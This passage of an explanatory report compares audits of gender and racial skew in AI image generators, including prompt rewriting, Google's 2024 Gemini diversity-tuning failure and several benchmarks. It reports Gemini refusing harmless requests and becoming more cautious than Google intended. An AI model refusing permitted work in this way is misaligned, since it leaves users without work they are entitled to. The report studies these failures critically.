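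The study's most striking result for a job is that 88.9% of the mechanics in the images were women, compared with about 2% in the workforce. This figure may be a copying error, because the published tables give mechanics and maids identical percentages for gender and for all six racial categories. Without the mechanics, the average across prompts is about 58% women, so the mild female skew does not depend on them.

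Cordero and colleagues found that 52.5% of the doctors in DALL-E 3's images were women, whereas Hammad and Sowah had found 82%. Both teams used the API, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. One study used the prompt "Show me a picture of a doctor" and the other used "a Doctor". OpenAI may also have changed the prompt rewriter between the two experiments.

### Audits that found mostly men

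Other researchers found the opposite skew in the same model. Cuevas Crespo's *Studies Reveal Gender and Ethnicity Biases in AI-Generated Images* describes two studies from Charles Sturt University in Australia that used DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT to draw medical students and pharmacists, alone and in groups. Women made up 29.7% of the pharmacists drawn, according to Hammad and Sowah, but they make up 64% of pharmacists in Australia. AJP's *Not representative of the diversity of pharmacists in Australia* reports that the pharmacists shown alone were all men with light skin. The women must therefore have come from the group pictures.

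Spennemann and Oddone also used ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, and only 6% of the academic librarians it drew were women (*What Do Librarians Look Like?* (2025)). *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped jobs by their gender balance in the Finnish workforce. DALL·E 3 drew women 3.2% of the time for gender-balanced jobs, and only 46.8% of the time for jobs in which more than 90% of workers are women.

Two other studies found that DALL-E skewed male. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), English prompts for workers in science and technology produced 27.9% women. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, all 100 generated hospital chief executives were men. If the rewriter had added "woman" to even one in twenty of those prompts, getting 100 men would have been very unlikely.

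Hammad and Sowah suggest that OpenAI changed its system after the Charles Sturt studies. That would explain why their own results were so much more female, but not why OpenAI's March 2025 evaluation found 86% men for DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor". If the dates of the tests were the whole explanation, the model would have had to shift from men to women and back.

Differences in prompt wording explain part of the disagreement. The study that Spennemann recalls used requests for "a typical curator", and the word "typical" invites a stereotype. In pictures from several platforms, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found more women than men for "person" and "warm person" but fewer for "competent person", so a single adjective can reverse a skew.

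The clearest pattern is in the access route.

| Audit | Access | Subject | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammad and Sowah | API | 30 professions | Majority in 28 |
| Cordero and colleagues | API | Jobs, activities and traits | 51.6% |
| Charles Sturt University | ChatGPT | Pharmacists, alone and in groups | 29.7% |
| *What Do Librarians Look Like?* | ChatGPT | Academic librarians | 6% |

With four audits of different subjects, this could be a coincidence, but the study that Spennemann recalls points to a mechanism. Only 79 of its 640 rewritten prompts specified a gender, so *a* was about 0.12, far below the 0.75 in Jun's early count. In that sample, ChatGPT mostly left gender to the image model, despite the instruction to specify it for every person.

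The software vendor OwnYourAI gives two more figures in its summary of Spennemann's research. When the rewritten prompt stated a gender, it was female 77.8% of the time. When it did not, 84.9% of the figures were men. That makes q about 0.78 and p0 about 0.15, and with a at 0.12 the formula gives

p = 0.12 × 0.78 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 23% women.

When the rewriter named a gender, it strongly favoured women, but it did so too seldom to stop the pictures from showing mostly men. If it had named a gender in 75% of the prompts, with the same q and p0, the share of women would have been 62%. The same image model could therefore lean male in ChatGPT and female through the API, depending on how often the rewriter named a gender.

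On those numbers, frequent rewriting would have over-corrected for librarians and curators by taking them from 15% women to 62%, past an equal-shares target. These figures fit the over-correction reading of the API results better than OpenAI's account of a female default does. But OpenAI described everything its trial users asked for, while Spennemann's figures cover two professions, so DALL·E 3 may have drawn mostly women overall and mostly men for many jobs.

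The 15% also doesn't isolate the image model's effect, because a rewritten prompt can influence gender without stating it. According to OwnYourAI, 95.2% of the figures were men when the prompt mentioned a blazer. Measuring DALL·E 3's own default for "a surgeon" would require sending that phrase to the image model unchanged. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared DALL·E 3 with and without automatic rewriting in an experiment with 1,891 participants, but they measured how well the pictures turned out, not the gender of the people in them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* reports that rewriting removed nearly 58% of the model's advantage over DALL·E 2.

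## Gemini in February 2024: a diversity correction that Google withdrew

Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI noticed that its prompt rewriter sometimes added diversity where it made no sense, as in the scene with the potato kings. Google discovered a similar fault only after launch. Its chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024, and Google turned the feature off about three weeks later because some of the pictures were historically absurd. The company blamed its own diversity tuning. So we know that Google tuned this version for diversity, but we don't know whether it did the same with the Gemini model that Balestri audited two years later.

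### The pictures and the pause

The pictures that spread on social media included a Black woman as a founding father of the United States, and Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. The Associated Press could not confirm which prompts had produced them, but reporters elsewhere got similar results. In a report by The Verge, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a member of staff reproduced the problem with German soldiers in the mobile app. The prompt "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman served in the Senate in 1922. A request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost only white men, so the fault did not affect every historical prompt every time. The New York Post asked for a pope and got a Southeast Asian woman and a Black man, according to The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*

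Gemini also refused some requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that Gemini would draw Black, Native American and Asian people on request but declined to draw white people. It also would not draw the Arab Spring or the George Floyd protests when the Associated Press tested it.

Google first promised to fix the historical pictures, then on 22 February paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised the next day. In a leaked letter reported by Fortune (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing, according to Quartz.

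In August 2024, Google brought back pictures of people with a new image model, Imagen 3. It announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would get the feature first, starting in English. Google mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming, but did not explain what it had changed in the diversity tuning.

### What Google said went wrong

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had built Gemini's image generation feature on Imagen 2, its image model at the time, and tuned it to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

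According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless prompts. He said these problems led the model to "overcompensate in some cases" and to be too conservative in others.

Raghavan did not describe the tuning. Google may have rewritten users' prompts, as OpenAI did, or trained the model further. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) notes that users made the same complaint about Meta's image generator, which also drew racially diverse founding fathers.

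Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at Google, came closest to naming a target in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. He said that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. He said only historical prompts needed further tuning. For gender, this suggests a target near equal shares, though he gave no number. It also means that Google never presented the diversity of its images for open-ended prompts as a mistake.

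### Overriding context and overshooting a proportion

People use "over-correction" for two failures. A generator can override context by changing something specified in the prompt or established by history, such as the gender of a pope. It can also overshoot a proportion, turning a shortage of women into a shortage of men when the prompt leaves gender open.

The definition used so far, with p0 and p1 on opposite sides of the target t, covers only the overshoot. For popes, t is 0%, and a share cannot fall below zero, so

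(p0 − 0) × (p1 − 0) ≥ 0

whatever the intervention does. A picture of a female pope is wrong, but it isn't an overshoot.

A generator can have one fault without the other. The table shows three imaginary versions of the same generator, where the target is equal shares of men and women among doctors.

| Diversity tuning | Women among popes | Women among doctors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, correct | 20%, too few |
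| Adds "man" or "woman" to every prompt with even odds | 50%, wrong | 50%, on target |
| Adds "woman" to 80% of the open prompts and "man" to the rest | 0%, correct | 80%, an overshoot |

The even odds in the second row give exactly the right result for doctors, but they also produce a female pope half the time. Google's explanation describes this kind of fault, in which tuning meant to show a range of people did so even where no range existed.

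Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* drew part of this distinction at the time, separating questions of stereotype from questions of history. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that depicting both history and the present accurately would take more nuance.

The documented failure in February 2024 was therefore that Gemini's diversity correction overrode context. The users who complained that Gemini had over-corrected towards women and people of colour were objecting to its historical scenes, such as those of Viking kings, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pauses AI Image-generation of People After Diversity Backlash*.

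### Did anyone count the women?

No published test gives the share of women in the Gemini app's images for open prompts during those three weeks, and outsiders could not measure it after the pause.

Google has, however, published gender shares for the underlying model. Its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) compares Imagen 3 with Imagen 2 on generic requests for people and on prompts for 140 professions, with 100 pictures per profession. Classifiers assigned the perceived gender.

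| Model | Women, generic prompts | Women, professions | Generic prompts that gave only one gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 2 | 32.7% | 30% | 50.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 37.5% | 36% | 15.5% |

The first row is an estimate of p0. Google measured the model, not the Gemini app, so these figures probably leave out the tuning that Raghavan described. They show a male skew relative to equal shares, so there was a skew to correct.

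Of the people Imagen 2 drew for generic prompts, 69.2% had one of the three lightest of ten skin tones, and 8.9% had one of the four darkest. A model with that skew would be unlikely to draw Black soldiers in German uniform without being asked to, which fits Google's admission that its tuning was responsible.

An overshoot would require p1 to be above 50%. If the tuning worked by adding gender words, the formula from the DALL·E 3 calculation shows when that would happen. With p0 at 32.7% and a gender word added to every prompt, "woman" would have to make up more than half of the added words. With a gender word added to half of the prompts, it would have to make up more than 67%. Both are possible, but there is no evidence for either. If Google aimed to reflect its users and chose genders in the same proportion, the app would not have overshot, because it would have drawn between about 33%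 and 50% women.

Nobody has published measurements of Gemini with and without its diversity tuning, like those that Wan and Chang made of DALL·E 3 with and without their fairness clause.

### The factuality tax

The pause prompted researchers to test how diversity instructions affect historical pictures in other models. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to propose the events and then to label which races or genders were present, based on Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

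The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of each group. They then repeated the request, adding either that the people should come "from diverse gender / racial groups" or that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender or race. A classifier identified the race and gender of every face.

Their two most relevant measures here are accuracy and surplus diversity. Accuracy is the share of possible races or genders that a picture correctly includes or leaves out, based on who was in the historical group. Surplus diversity is the number of races or genders in the picture minus the number in the historical group, all divided by the number possible. If only men took part in an event and the picture also shows women, the surplus is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%.

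The table gives DALL·E 3's averages for the "irrespective" instruction, along with two attempts to repair the damage.

| Request | Accuracy, race | Surplus, race | Accuracy, gender | Surplus, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Also told to think step by step | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| Also given facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

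The instruction lowered accuracy by eight to nine points for both race and gender. One gender too many in a picture counts as a surplus of 50%. After subtracting pictures with a gender missing, the surplus of 5.2% therefore corresponds to an extra gender in about one picture in ten, and the surplus of 21.1% to about four in ten.

Wan and colleagues report a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The figure averages increases of 57% for race and 307% for gender, and the gender increase is so high mainly because gender divergence started at only 5.2%. For the other instruction, all four of DALL·E 3's published gender scores are identical to Stable Diffusion's, probably because of a copying error. The result hardly depends on those scores, since the "irrespective" instruction alone gives a 305% increase for gender.

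Averaged over both instructions, 38.6% of the gender cases became more diverse, and about two thirds of those became less accurate. For race, 54.7% became more diverse, and 63.8% of those became less accurate. DALL·E 3 also often got the groups wrong given the plain request, so the diversity instruction did not cause every error. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may have contributed to the errors on the plain request.

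The researchers tried to fix the problem by telling a language model to think step by step before writing the image prompt, but this failed. The reasoning it generated sometimes included the fact that only men had taken part in an event, followed by a plan to include women anyway, because the instruction to diversify still took priority. Supplying the facts as guidance for the picture worked much better and brought the gender surplus close to zero.

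In this experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt reproduces the kind of mistake that Gemini made. The experiment doesn't test whether diversity tuning makes models draw too many women as doctors, because every case has a historically correct answer.

### DivBench and the two directions of error

*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) describes a later benchmark, DivBench, which has 60 prompts. Twenty leave both gender and race open, such as "professor" and "software developer". Another 20 fix the gender, such as "pope" and "nun", and the last 20 fix the race, such as "samurai" and "viking". Each model generates 100 images per prompt.

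DivBench uses two scores because a single score could not distinguish too much variety from too little. Precision measures how well the people shown fit what the prompt allows, so a female pope lowers it. Recall measures how much of the permitted variety appears, so a generator that draws only male professors has low recall. A generator can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other, depending on whether it varies people too little or too much.

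Most of the models showed too little variety. *Beyond Overcorrection* plots the scores without printing their values, so the order of the methods is more useful than the size of the gaps. Adobe's commercial generator Firefly changed attributes that the prompt had fixed, and so did Fair Diffusion. Friedrich and colleagues proposed Fair Diffusion in 2023 as a way to steer the sampling steps towards a chosen gender or race. In its original form it ignores context, so it steers an image of a pope in the same way as an image of a professor.

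The best balance came from methods that first use a language model to either rewrite the prompt or decide whether to apply Fair Diffusion. Unlike random steering, a language model has usually learned that popes are men, so it can leave "pope" alone and still vary the gender for "professor".

A language model does not guarantee this, because it may apply its instructions based on the wrong feature of a prompt. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, the rewritten prompt for "a group of rich people" specified a diverse group, but the one for "rich people" did not. They also requested "a successful person" 20 times, and none of the rewritten prompts mentioned gender. All 20 pictures showed what appeared to be a young white man. The correction seemed to depend on whether the prompt included the words "a group of".

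Deciding which prompts leave gender open is also partly a matter of judgement. DivBench lists "president of the united states" among the prompts that fix gender, although a woman can hold the office, and "sumo wrestler" among those that leave it open, although professional sumo excludes women.

A more important limit for the question of gender skew is that DivBench uses "over-diversification" only for diversity that overrides context. A generator that draws 100 female professors loses no precision, because a professor can be a woman. It scores low on recall, just as it would if it had drawn 100 men. By this standard, the 2025 Gemini model's 93.7% women would count as too little diversity. The benchmark can show that a correction ignores context, but not that it pushed the share of women past its target.

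### From Imagen 2 to the later Gemini models

The episode does support one part of the over-correction explanation. Google was willing to change who appeared in its pictures, released such a change without adequate testing, and intended to keep diversifying open prompts. This makes it more plausible that Google would intervene on gender.

Several things weaken the inference from the 2024 incident to the 2025 model. First, Raghavan describes Gemini as a product separate from Google's underlying models, and attributes the fault to tuning of the app's image feature. Balestri tested a model through Google's cloud API, so a correction that Google made only in the app would not have affected the results.

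The model is also different. Imagen 2 was a dedicated image model that Google attached to a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image takes in and produces both text and images, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*. It builds on Gemini's own earlier image generation, The Decoder reports in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash upgrades AI image editing with better prompt accuracy*. Google could have carried over its training data, rater guidelines or diversity instructions, but it has not said that it did.

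The change in the pictures is hard to explain if Google kept the 2024 correction. Most of the outcry that year was about race, because Gemini added Black and Asian people where they did not belong, yet the 2025 model drew 95.9% white faces for neutral prompts. For the old tuning to produce the 2025 pictures, Google would have had to remove the part about race and greatly strengthen the part about gender.

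Google's models from the period in between don't show a growing push towards women either. Imagen 3 drew more women than Imagen 2, and far fewer prompts produced only one gender, but it still drew mostly men. This looks like a correction that fell short. Google also tested Imagen 3 for mismatches between its pictures and historically defined groups, and reports that it behaved as users would expect. Contreras later found that Imagen 4 drew close to equal shares of men and women overall. These are all dedicated image models, though, so they are better evidence of what Google was aiming for than of what Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would draw.

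The embarrassment of 2024 may have made Google more careful about historical accuracy while leaving its approach to open prompts unchanged, which is what Krawczyk had announced. Google DeepMind lists "historically accurate scenes" among the intended uses of Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025. A model could depict popes correctly and still draw a woman nearly every time the prompt doesn't specify a person's gender.

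The episode makes it somewhat more plausible that Google deliberately corrected for gender in the 2025 model, but it is weak evidence that such a correction caused the female skew. Google's later disclosures don't help settle the question, because the *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions an evaluation of representation without giving its results, and the cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image contain no gender shares.

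## Open-weight models that skew in opposite directions

OpenAI and Google can change a user's request before their image models receive it, and outsiders can't switch that step off. But a researcher can download an open-weight model and send it the exact words of a prompt. If open-weight models also skew towards opposite genders, opposite skews can arise without hidden prompt rewriting.

### Six models draw hospital staff

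For this reason, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, ran six open-weight models on their own computers. Five ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in September 2025: HunyuanImage 2.1 from Tencent, HiDream-I1-dev from HiDream.ai, Qwen-Image from Alibaba, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from Stability AI. The sixth, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), is older but still popular.

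Vandewiele and colleagues used each model to generate portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. The prompts used either the word "portrait" alone or "portrait" with one of the adjectives "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination, 15,000 in all, and labelled them by hand. They replaced 68 pictures that they could not label, mostly because these showed both a man and a woman or nobody at all.

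The table gives the share of women in the plain portraits.

| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 10% | 80% | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| SDXL | 3% | 16% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 1% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1% | 1% | 21% | 2% | 100% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

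FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women for four of the five jobs, while Qwen-Image drew only men for every job except nursing. For paramedics, the two models differed by 96 percentage points. The widest gap Balestri found between Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 was about 86 points, for "a human being". So two models can skew at least as far apart as those products even when nothing rewrites the user's prompt.

Women made up 83% of the surgeons in FLUX.1-dev's images, compared with 17% of surgeons in the UK in the statistics that Vandewiele and colleagues cite. Black Forest Labs has not announced any diversity tuning, so this gap isn't clear evidence of over-correction.

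Other results don't fit diversity tuning well. FLUX.1-dev drew 90% of cardiologists as men. Counting all the qualifiers, the six models made 3,000 pictures of nurses, and every nurse was a woman. Tuning a model to vary gender within each job should produce at least a few male nurses.

However, each prompt began with "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR", which Vandewiele and colleagues added because a few trial pictures had not looked like photographs. They do not report gender shares without this text. They also ran HunyuanImage 2.1 at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. In its model card on Hugging Face, *HunyuanImage-2.1* (2025), Tencent lists only sizes of around 2,048 × 2,048 as supported and warns of visual flaws in smaller pictures.

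### How one adjective changes the result

The qualifiers had a large effect in some models. The next table leaves out nurses and averages the share of women over the other four jobs.

| Model | Plain portrait | "Beautiful" | "Corporate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67% | 88% | 40% |
| SDXL | 9% | 34% | 16% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 7% | 37% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 6% | 47% | 4–7% |
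| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The entry of 4–7% is a range because the published counts for corporate paramedics add up to 110 pictures out of 100.

Adding "beautiful" to the prompt raised the average share of women in every model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it raised the share of women among paramedics from 21% to 79%. A prompt rewriter that adds a flattering adjective could cause the same kind of reversal, even if it never names a gender and wasn't designed to increase diversity. So a female skew in a product with a rewriter doesn't necessarily come from an attempt to correct gender imbalance.

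Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, but their counts support this clearly only for FLUX.1-dev, where the share of women among surgeons fell from 83% to 33%. In HiDream-I1-dev, "corporate" raised the share of women among hospital directors from 28% to 75%. Across the five models other than FLUX.1-dev, women made up about 5% of the figures in plain portraits and about 9% in corporate ones. Models that already draw almost no women can't draw many fewer, so the counts may understate how much the word shifts depictions towards men.

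Even the word "neutral" did not produce balance. Qwen-Image still drew no women outside nursing, and FLUX.1-dev still drew 98% of paramedics as women.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

A skew can also change between releases of the same model family. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four Stable Diffusion versions. They used 20 jobs, with five phrasings per job, and each version made 20 pictures per phrasing. DeepFace, a program Balestri also used, labelled 76.4% of the figures as men. Half of the jobs are traditionally male and half traditionally female, and women average about 50% of the workforce across them, so the pictures skew male relative to both the workforce and an equal split.

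Gender balance did not steadily improve in newer versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In traditionally female jobs, the share fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions.

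Gupta and Brown think this uneven improvement suggests a targeted correction. As with Gemini and Nova Canvas, nobody observed such a correction. New data or captions could also have changed the results for some jobs but not others.

The exact percentages are doubtful because DeepFace's labels for nurses look unreliable. It classified 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among the 500 SDXL nurses they labelled by hand. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that DeepFace mistook many women for men. Gupta and Brown checked 50 random pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but a sample of that size would include only two or three nurses.

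A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose that DeepFace missed 40% of the women in every job and never mistook a man for a woman. The 23.6% of figures it labelled as women would then correspond to

23.6% / 0.6 = 39% women,

and the share of men would fall from 76% to 61%. The male skew would survive, but at less than half its measured size relative to equal shares. The same error is unlikely to have affected Balestri's audit as much, because DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's figures as women. Gupta and Brown used small pictures of people at work, whose faces may have been harder to classify.

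They also made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five jobs. It drew 80% of programmers as men, 100% of construction workers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. These figures average 70%, although the paper's text gives 68.5%. The Stable Diffusion models averaged 84.5% for the same jobs.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Gupta and Brown chose the five jobs because the Stable Diffusion models had stereotyped them most, and the GPT pictures were larger, which may have helped DeepFace to recognise women. But the results show that GPT-image-1's male skew was not unusual compared with those of open-weight models. That fits Balestri's suggestion that its successor, GPT Image 1.5, skews male for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't show what those reasons are.

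### FLUX on everyday prompts

The female skew of FLUX.1-dev looks much less general in a larger study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025). Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 neutral prompts, such as a person mowing the lawn or a person working as a dentist. Of these, 1,405 were about activities, 737 about places, 500 about objects and 575 about occupations. Two FLUX models and three Stable Diffusion models each generated 200 pictures per prompt.

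A vision-language model then identified each person's gender. It made one mistake on a test set of 229 photographs that humans had labelled. Girrbach and colleagues dropped pictures that showed no clear gender or included both men and women, which left 2,293,295 of 3,217,000. They also dropped a prompt for any model that had fewer than 100 usable pictures.

All five models tended to draw men unless the subject was stereotypically feminine. On average, women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies, but 9% of those playing video games and 3% of those mowing lawns. The models largely agreed on which prompts leaned female. Occupation prompts gave the most extreme results, and most produced almost only men.

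Girrbach and colleagues compared the pictures for 365 occupations with the US workforce. The table, based on their published figures, shows how often each model exaggerated the existing gender majority and how often it drew a higher share of women than the workforce has.

| Model | Mostly male jobs drawn as more male | Mostly female jobs drawn as more female | All jobs drawn with more women than in the workforce |
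|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% | 37% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% | 29% |

The model that Girrbach and colleagues call Flux is probably FLUX.1-dev, judging by the settings. In nearly two thirds of the jobs, it drew a smaller share of women than the workforce has. It usually made mostly male jobs look even more male, which a uniform push towards women would have prevented.

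Other tests also found that FLUX models skew male. FLUX1.1 pro, a related commercial model, drew mostly men in Contreras's audit, and the male skew in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* comes from a FLUX model as well as DALL-E. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), a program searched for neutral prompts that would make FLUX draw women, but the prompts it found produced only 40% women. Limited computing power may have weakened that search.

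FLUX.1-dev may lean female mainly for jobs in health and care, which would reconcile these results. FLUX was one of three models in the everyday-prompts study that drew mostly women as dentists, although only about 40% of US dentists are women. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew mostly female surgeons for some prompts, so this kind of reversal is not unique to FLUX.

The settings may explain the rest. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1-dev to produce the guided prediction in a single pass, with the guidance scale as an input, a method called guidance distillation (*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, 2026). Girrbach and colleagues set this built-in scale to 3.5. Vandewiele and colleagues report only the ordinary scale, which they left at 1.0. A difference in the built-in scale could matter, because guidance strongly affected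 gender in Kim and colleagues' tests of FLUX.2. The hospital prompts also asked for portraits and HDR photography, while the everyday prompts for Flux did not.

Balestri found that both Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 drew more men for "an individual" than for "a person". In the everyday-prompts study, Girrbach and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they varied the opening words of their prompts. "Individual" leaned more male than the other openings, and "person" leaned more female than average. The effect was small, unlike the 28-point difference in GPT Image 1.5, but it makes it more likely that the two products learned a common association rather than matching by chance.

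### What the developers disclose

Comparing how developers made FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image would help explain why the two models differ on hospital jobs. The table lists what is public about the four newer models outside the Stable Diffusion family.

| Model | Training pictures | Captions | Filters for safety and looks | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Billions, about 13% of them in a "people" category | From the web, machine-written, and a mixture of both | Both | Human choices of the best and worst pictures, then a reward model |
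| HiDream-I1 | Web datasets and internal copyrighted pictures | Machine-written | Both | Tuning on attractive pictures, then distillation |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | Undisclosed | Structured, at four lengths | Undisclosed | Human feedback on looks and structure |
| FLUX.1-dev | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Guidance distillation, otherwise undisclosed |

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the most data-preparation steps. Its team removed sexual and violent pictures early on and unattractive ones later. It then added portraits, including pictures of celebrities and cartoon characters, with machine-written captions about faces, expressions and clothes. In the last round, it kept only the best-looking pictures in each category. The report describes balancing the data by subject, picture size and the language of any text in the picture, but not by gender.

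Qwen-Image also places the user's words inside a fixed instruction before encoding them. The instruction is to describe details such as colour, quantity and shape, and is unrelated to gender. Running a model locally therefore removes the hidden rewriting but not all the text the developer added.

According to *HiDream-I1* (2025), HiDream.ai used a safety classifier and an aesthetic scorer from LAION. The scorer may have shared the lean towards women that Taylor and colleagues found in LAION's predictor, but HiDream-I1-dev still drew only male surgeons. An aesthetic filter may raise the share of women in the data, but it is not enough to make a model lean female for every job.

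The tested HiDream model is also distilled. HiDream.ai trained it to reproduce a slower model's output in 28 steps instead of about 50, using a second network to check whether its pictures looked real. Distillation can reduce the variety of a model's pictures, so it may have turned a strong male majority into an almost complete one. Nobody has compared the two versions' gender shares. The developer's next model, described in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), also went through safety and aesthetic filtering.

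Tencent discloses less about its data. It recommends running HunyuanImage 2.1 with an optional prompt rewriter, so people who use it may see different gender shares from those in the hospital study. For the later HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent collected 10 billion pictures and filtered them for clarity and visual appeal, but *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts* lists the training data and reward models as undisclosed.

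Black Forest Labs discloses the least. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) works out the structure of FLUX.1 from the public code, but notes that the company has not revealed the dataset or training details. NVIDIA's documentation for FLUX.1 Kontext, a related model that also edits images, lists the data collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed".

The documented training steps do not explain the difference between the models. Qwen-Image and HiDream-I1 were both trained with selection for attractive pictures, and HunyuanImage 2.1 was tuned to produce them, yet all three drew mostly men outside nursing. FLUX.1-dev, which drew mostly women, may have been trained in the same way or quite differently.

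Machine-written captions could make the results more extreme in either direction. A captioning model will probably mention whether a pictured surgeon is a man or a woman. If nearly all captions state a gender, the image model is trained on few examples captioned just "a surgeon", so it has little data on the gender balance for a neutral prompt. Small differences among those few examples could then decide the default. This is a hypothesis, since none of these developers reports how often their captions state a gender.

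### Are these models an uncorrected comparison group?

Ideally, Gemini would be compared with models known to have had no gender correction, but this is not known of any of the models here. The accounts of Qwen-Image and HiDream-I1 describe no demographic balancing, but their developers could have balanced the data without reporting it. The Qwen team, for example, added pictures in categories where its model did badly, but does not list all of those categories. There is no account of the data for FLUX.1-dev, the most important model for this comparison.

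These models also don't show what unfiltered web data would produce, because even early Stable Diffusion versions were trained on a selection. According to *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), the filters for versions 1.2 to 1.4 kept only large pictures with a high aesthetic score and little risk of watermarks or sexual content. The paper warns that such filtering might amplify biases.

The models are still useful for judging how surprising a female skew is. One in six of the models in the hospital study drew mostly women. Suppose that none of those models had been corrected for gender, that the same proportion holds for uncorrected models in general, and that half of all corrected models draw mostly women. A female majority would then be three times as likely from a corrected model as from an uncorrected one, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer had corrected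 for gender should raise that to 75% after seeing one. If uncorrected models never drew mostly women, a female majority would prove that the developer had made a correction.

Those proportions are only illustrative, and one in six is probably too high for prompts that don't mention a job. FLUX.1-dev's female majority comes from a few hospital portraits, whereas Gemini drew almost only women for phrases as general as "a person". None of these studies gave the open-weight models such a phrase on its own. Anyone with a suitable computer could run Balestri's four prompts on FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. A female majority as large as Gemini's in either model would considerably weaken the case for over-correction.

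## Tuning experiments that compare a model before and after

An audit of a finished model measures the share of women after any correction (p1), but over-correction also depends on the share beforehand (p0). Researchers can measure both in open-weight models. They apply the correction themselves and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so they know what caused the change in share. They also choose the target, which is nearly always equal shares.

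These experiments show how common methods behave and where they overshoot, though not what Google did to Gemini. The main obstacle is that most papers on debiasing report scores that, like the parity difference in *T2I-BiasBench*, don't show which gender is in the majority.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

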